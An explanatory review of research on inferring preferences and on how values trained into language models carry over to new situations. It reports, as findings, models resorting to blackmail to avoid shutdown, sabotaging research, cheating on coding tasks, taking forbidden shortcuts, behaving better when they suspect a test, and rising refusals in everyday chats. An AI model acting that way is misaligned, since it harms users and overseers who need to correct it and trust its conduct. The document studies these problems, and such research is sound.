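*Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* by Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) reports a study of 19 graduate students. Each student did a short six-step assembly task and built a model aeroplane in 17 steps, choosing their own order for both. The researchers inferred a reward function from the short task, used it to predict each next step on the aeroplane, and checked the predictions against the students' choices.

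The reward function had six weights. Two were for continuing with the same part or the same tool, and the other four were for doing physically or mentally demanding steps early or late. The students rated how demanding each step was, so the system could compare screwing in a long bolt with attaching a propeller.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Pick any possible step at random | 54.3% |
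| Use the six features with random weights | 82.8% |
| Use the weights inferred from the short task | 86.6% |

Most of the accuracy came from the features and the structure of the task, since few steps are left to choose from near the end. The inferred weights added 3.8 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Predicting the first step is a harder test because there were three possible first steps, and the system got it right for 11 of the 19 students. A baseline using the average weights of the other students would have been useful, because without it the gain could partly reflect what most people prefer.

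One error came from a surface cue. A student who liked to leave physically demanding steps until last also did the more mentally demanding steps late in the short task. The system inferred both preferences, but only the physical one carried over. Another student left the propeller hub until the end, apparently to avoid breaking the propellers. The system couldn't have learned this preference from the short task, which had no fragile parts.

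### Predicting people's withheld answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, some of which they repeated two weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld from the model the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and they removed questions that overlapped substantially with others.

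| Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best prediction is 92% as accurate as people's own second answers. That sounds impressive, but giving everyone the most common answer is already 75% as accurate. It is more informative that the model closed 13.5 of the 20.2 points between those two baselines, or about two-thirds of the gap. (As with the traveller's repeated answers, people's own consistency is not a strict ceiling.)

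This is good evidence that a model can use what it knows about someone to predict answers it hasn't seen, but many of the other survey answers were about similar subjects. Park and colleagues also had the model predict people's choices in economic games with real money. The interviews and surveys did not help there. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices.

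Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. In all four public datasets they re-examined, predicting each question's average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's individual predictions. One dataset was *Twin-2K-500* (2025), in which about 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions and later answered some of them again. On a scale where 100 means exact agreement, the model scored 72.7, the average answer 75.6 and people's own repeated answers 81.6.

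The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the baseline uses other people's answers to the same question. The scoring also gives partial credit for being close, which favours guesses near the middle. So the researchers also looked at how each person's answers differed from the average. In *Twin-2K-500*, 61% of the variation in these differences was stable over about four weeks. Most of it was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

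The model did much better on questions about policies than on the others, although people's views were about equally stable on both kinds. Park and colleagues similarly found that interviews helped predict attitudes but not choices in games. A history may help only with questions it bears on, though Ahn and colleagues point out that the model may also be failing to use relevant information.

The models did capture some differences between individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with models of them in 19 new studies. When Ahn and colleagues analysed most of these data, the best predictions explained 4.4% of the variation in how people differed from the average. When they paired each person with predictions made for someone else, this fell to less than 0.04%. The same shuffling test supported Aguiar's result on economic choices.

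Training on more human answers doesn't necessarily help with new questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes work by Kim and Lee in which a model trained on past General Social Surveys was good at filling in answers individuals had skipped, but worse at predicting answers to questions that had never been on the survey. Ahn and colleagues found a larger drop in a model trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 new ones, where GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8% without that training.

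## Values trained into language models and tested in unlike situations

The language models in those studies predict what people will say. Developers also train models to act on values they choose, such as honesty or respect for a user's decisions, but they can't write training examples for every situation a model will meet. Here the developer is the person whose preference the model has to infer from examples of the conduct they want and apply to new situations. The model's behaviour in those situations shows which value it learned.

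Suppose a company trains a model on conversations in which it refuses to help users cheat customers. These examples fit both "don't deceive people" and "refuse when a user asks for something dishonest". The company then uses the model as an agent that manages its accounts by itself with software tools. A false entry would let the model meet its monthly target. No user has asked for anything dishonest, so only the first rule forbids the false entry.

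A tester has to judge such a model by what it does, since it doesn't score each option as a reward model would. But the developer controls the source evidence completely, so they can change one thing in the examples, retrain the model and see how its behavior changes in the target situations.

### Training near the test and far from it

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to stop an engineer from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios of this kind to test which training carries over to new situations. In each of three scenarios, Anthropic's model, Claude, acts as an agent with a strong goal that it could achieve unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The score is the share of runs in which Claude takes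 the unethical option, averaged over the three scenarios. These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished its initial training on text before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it couldn't have memorised them.

| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which Claude behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons in the answers | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
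| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The small gain in the second row is surprising because all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed Claude resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test.

For the third row, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, then deleted them before training. The best set of instructions was to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. In one answer, Claude had the chance to falsify performance data to make up for an unfair comparison. It worked through its obligations and decided to object to the comparison openly.

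Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. The results fit that conclusion, but the instructions that added reasoning also put particular values into the answers, such as deference to humans, and the test requires those same values. Training on answers that state the values without arguing for them would help separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the values.

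In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approval while keeping people in charge. A model can't learn a narrow habit such as "don't send the threatening email" from conversations like this.

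The advice resembled the test more than its format suggests, though. To produce the dilemmas, the researchers gave a model a summary of the misconduct that worried them and asked it for relevant principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Many of the users in the dilemmas could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the test presented the same temptation. Like a compositional test, it combined familiar elements in a new way, since Claude now faced the temptation itself.

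The researchers also removed steps from the process that produced the advice. Normally, Claude improves the user's question, drafts an answer under extra instructions, then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped improving the questions, the rate of misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The dilemmas alone did little, and nearly all the benefit depended on the final answers.

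The comparison between 3 million tokens of advice and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios is complicated because only the advice answers were rewritten. The answers to the test-like scenarios came from extra instructions alone. Before the rewriting, the test-like examples reduced misconduct to 3% and the advice only to 19%, though there was a tenth as much advice. Rewriting both sets of answers would show how much of the advice's advantage comes from the unlike situations and how much from better answers.

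Training on advice has a clearer advantage on a broader test. The researchers ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misconduct, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. It beat the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, even though the two were about equal on the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on test-like scenarios and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test less reliable, because the score improves more than the conduct it is meant to measure.

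### Rewarding good conduct in one field

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for transfer across a much wider set of tests in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations that each call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 fields, such as health or law. In one conversation, a blogger asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. The model earns reward for withdrawing the claim and offering only evidence the blogger can check.

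These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary training data made up the rest. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing, all of it on ordinary data. The researchers compared the two on 53 other evaluations of deception, safety, health advice and related conduct. The trait-trained model did better on 44, and 30 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on 3. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

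A stricter experiment used only health conversations for the 5% and tested the model outside health. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. Some of these evaluations gave the model programming tasks with no honest solution to see whether it would cheat, and its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Conversations about symptoms and medicines contain nothing specific to programming, so the model must have learned something more general from them.

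The researchers ran further comparisons to exclude other explanations:

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model practised the tested subject | Leave health and science out of the trait data, then test on health | Similar gains |
| The conversations help whatever the reward | Same conversations, with reward for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests (7 with the trait reward) |
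| The model just refuses more | Count only questions that neither model refused | Higher scores on 19 of 20 tests |
| The gains appear only on artificial questions | Use the 16 evaluations drawn from real use | Higher scores on 14 of 16 |

The second comparison is the most convincing, because it changes only what earns the reward.

The result about refusals is weaker than it looks. Seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for all 20. The change is close to zero on a test of scheming (0.002) and on a test of deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003). Refusing may be the right response to some of those questions, so leaving refusals out could also hide real improvement. But refusals in everyday chats also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

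General ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The trait-trained model improved by 4.7 points on a graduate-level science test and 7.1 points on a software engineering test. Jagadeesh and colleagues report these figures to show that the training did no damage, but a more capable model may answer medical questions more accurately without caring more about accuracy. The error bars reflect variation between test samples but not between training runs, although a different random start can change what a model learns.

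The training also made good conduct harder to override with a prompt. When the models were prompted to play a medical adviser who gives bad guidance, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompting for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to prompts.

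### Training one value and measuring the others

With 15 traits in the training data, we can't tell which trait improved which test result. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained each model on a single value and measured how its other values changed. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, including "honest creative feedback" and "calibrated uncertainty" (admitting the limits of what one knows).

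The test cases are value conflict scenarios. Each consists of a situation, two actions, and two values that support different actions. Suppose a gardener demands a yes or no on whether to prune the roses before a frost, and the right answer depends on the local climate. A plain "yes" respects the gardener's wishes, while an answer that explains the uncertainty is better calibrated. These scenarios differ from the conflict cases used to separate two interpretations of someone's choices, because a model can hold both values and still have to rank them.

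Let a be a model's score for following value v₂ before training, from 0 to 1, averaged over all the scenarios that involve v₂. Let a′ be its score after training on value v₁. The effect of one value on the other is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if the score falls

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for honest feedback, and training on calibrated uncertainty raises this to 0.7. G is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. If the score fell to 0.45 instead, G would be −0.15/0.6, or −0.25, and the model would have lost a quarter of its original score. A rise of 0.05 gives a G of 0.5 if the score starts at 0.9, but only about 0.06 if it starts at 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that the plain difference in scores ranked the effects almost identically.

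They calculated G for 49 trained values and all 66 tested ones, using four open models and two training methods. The methods were direct preference optimization on 4,000 comparisons per model and fine-tuning on 5,000 written examples. On average, training closed between 26% and 42% of the gap for the value it targeted, depending on the model and method. In one set of results, the average effect, ignoring direction, was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others, so the side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect. The worst side effect was a loss of 0.79.

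Developers want to predict these side effects before training. Comparing written descriptions of the values barely helped, since the similarity of two descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the effect of one value on the other. The best methods based on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, reached 0.45. One of them represents a value by the average difference between the activations for answers that follow it and those for answers that violate it. Two values count as similar if these differences point in similar directions.

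No symmetric similarity measure could score much above 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second differently from how training on the second affects the first. The method's correlation of 0.45 is well below that, so it can help choose which side effects to test for but can't replace the tests. Still, 0.45 is much higher than 0.05, which is a reason not to assume that two values with similar-sounding definitions will change together.

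The side effects also depend on how a developer teaches the value. The tables of effects for two models taught by the same method had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for models taught by different methods. The methods also used different examples and starting points, which could explain some or all of the gap. Some of the agreement between models may come from values that rise or fall under almost any training. Subtracting each tested value's average change would show how much.

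In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on six values each, then inserted a reply that violated one of those values into the conversation. Models trained on values with similar activations were more likely to return to good conduct (correlation 0.43). But each test scenario set only one of the model's six values against a value it was not trained on, so the experiment did not test how a model handles a new conflict between two trained values.

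### Tastes picked up from stories

Models can also learn things from training examples that no character in them says or does. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers wrote thousands of short stories in which one person helps another with a task. The helper always gives good advice, but the narration hints at how the helper feels about the work. One helper's fingers settle on a spreadsheet like a pianist's on the keys, while another's stop mid-keystroke. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to write these stories, then asked it, as an ordinary assistant, to choose between tasks.

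| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over finding comforting films or books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no logic puzzles and no statement such as "I prefer spreadsheets" for the model to copy, so the model was probably not just repeating familiar wording.

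It is less certain which preference carried over. In one set of stories, the helpers liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, and in the other set they had the opposite tastes. The model may have chosen logic puzzles because it had picked up a taste for analytical work or an aversion to emotional work. The traveller example has the same problem, because the train was always both cheaper and cleaner. The effect was also uneven, since stories in which helpers liked spreadsheets raised the model's choice of logic puzzles by 25 points compared with neutral stories, while stories in which they disliked spreadsheets lowered it by only 4.

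Whether the assistant picks up a trait also depends on which character has it. The researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different odd habits, such as bringing up bees or crows when someone told them not to do something. The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. In another experiment, the characters differed only in the university named on their belongings, which had no role in the story. The assistant adopted a character's habit 49.6% of the time if the character was linked to an elite university and 21.7% otherwise.

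Developers do train models on stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained on fictional stories about admirable AI systems combined with documents about Claude's constitution, which cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. But *Story Imprinting* used small, artificial datasets, and in some of its experiments, mixing the stories with text like that used in a model's initial training made the effect much weaker.

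### One value or several habits?

Suppose health training taught a model three separate habits: admitting weak evidence, declining risky requests and reporting its own mistakes. Its scores would rise on tests of accuracy, safety and honesty about code, just as they would if it had learned one value, such as not misleading or harming people. Counting the improved tests can't show whether it learned the habits or the value, because each test may measure a different habit.

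Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a common factor by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. If one value governed everything, a model that did well on one evaluation should tend to do well on the rest. The average rank correlation was only 0.107. The strongest single pattern accounted for 28.2% of the variation between models, compared with 15% to 21% when the researchers shuffled the scores. Even two tests of whether a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded were not strongly correlated.

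The evaluations have something in common, but most differences between these models are specific to particular tests. This doesn't rule out a value that transfers, because released models differ for many reasons, and a single change in training could still improve all of them on most tests. The health-only experiment is better evidence about transfer because it changes the training directly.

The results from training on single values are evidence against a general shift towards good conduct. If strengthening one good value also strengthened the others, large negative effects would be rare, but Liu and colleagues found many. They also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to flatter users. However, some losses are unavoidable in value conflict scenarios, because a model that gives more weight to one value must sometimes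 give less to another.

Conflict cases, where a habit and a value lead to different answers, would be a more direct test. If someone asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, a habit of hedging produces a vague reply, while a concern not to mislead people produces a plain "no". OpenAI's evaluations include a similar test of whether the model asks for clarification it doesn't need. On questions that neither model refused, the trait-trained model's score rose from 0.260 to 0.352. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model had only learned to be cautious.

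A model can also recall a value without acting on it, which is one form of the facsimile problem. After training on documents about the constitution, Claude gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character the documents describe. However, they also found that models with better recall of the constitution blackmailed less often.

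### When a model suspects a test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognise that they are being tested and speculate about the test's purpose. A model that behaves well in such a test may have learned either "be honest" or "be honest when someone may be checking". Tests that the model recognises can't distinguish between the two, because they lead to different behaviour only in situations the model thinks are real.

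In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Its success rate moved in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. An agent that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore fail a test of a value that it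 follows in practice.

A developer needs to report whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, as well as how often it suspects one. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the report on Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic linked suspicion of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

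Evaluations drawn from real use reduce the problem, and OpenAI's trait-trained model still beat its baseline on most of them. Its average gain on these was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. The evaluations drawn from real use may leave less room for improvement, or some of the gain on the others may depend on the model recognising a test. Running the same cases with and without the signs of a test would help distinguish these explanations.
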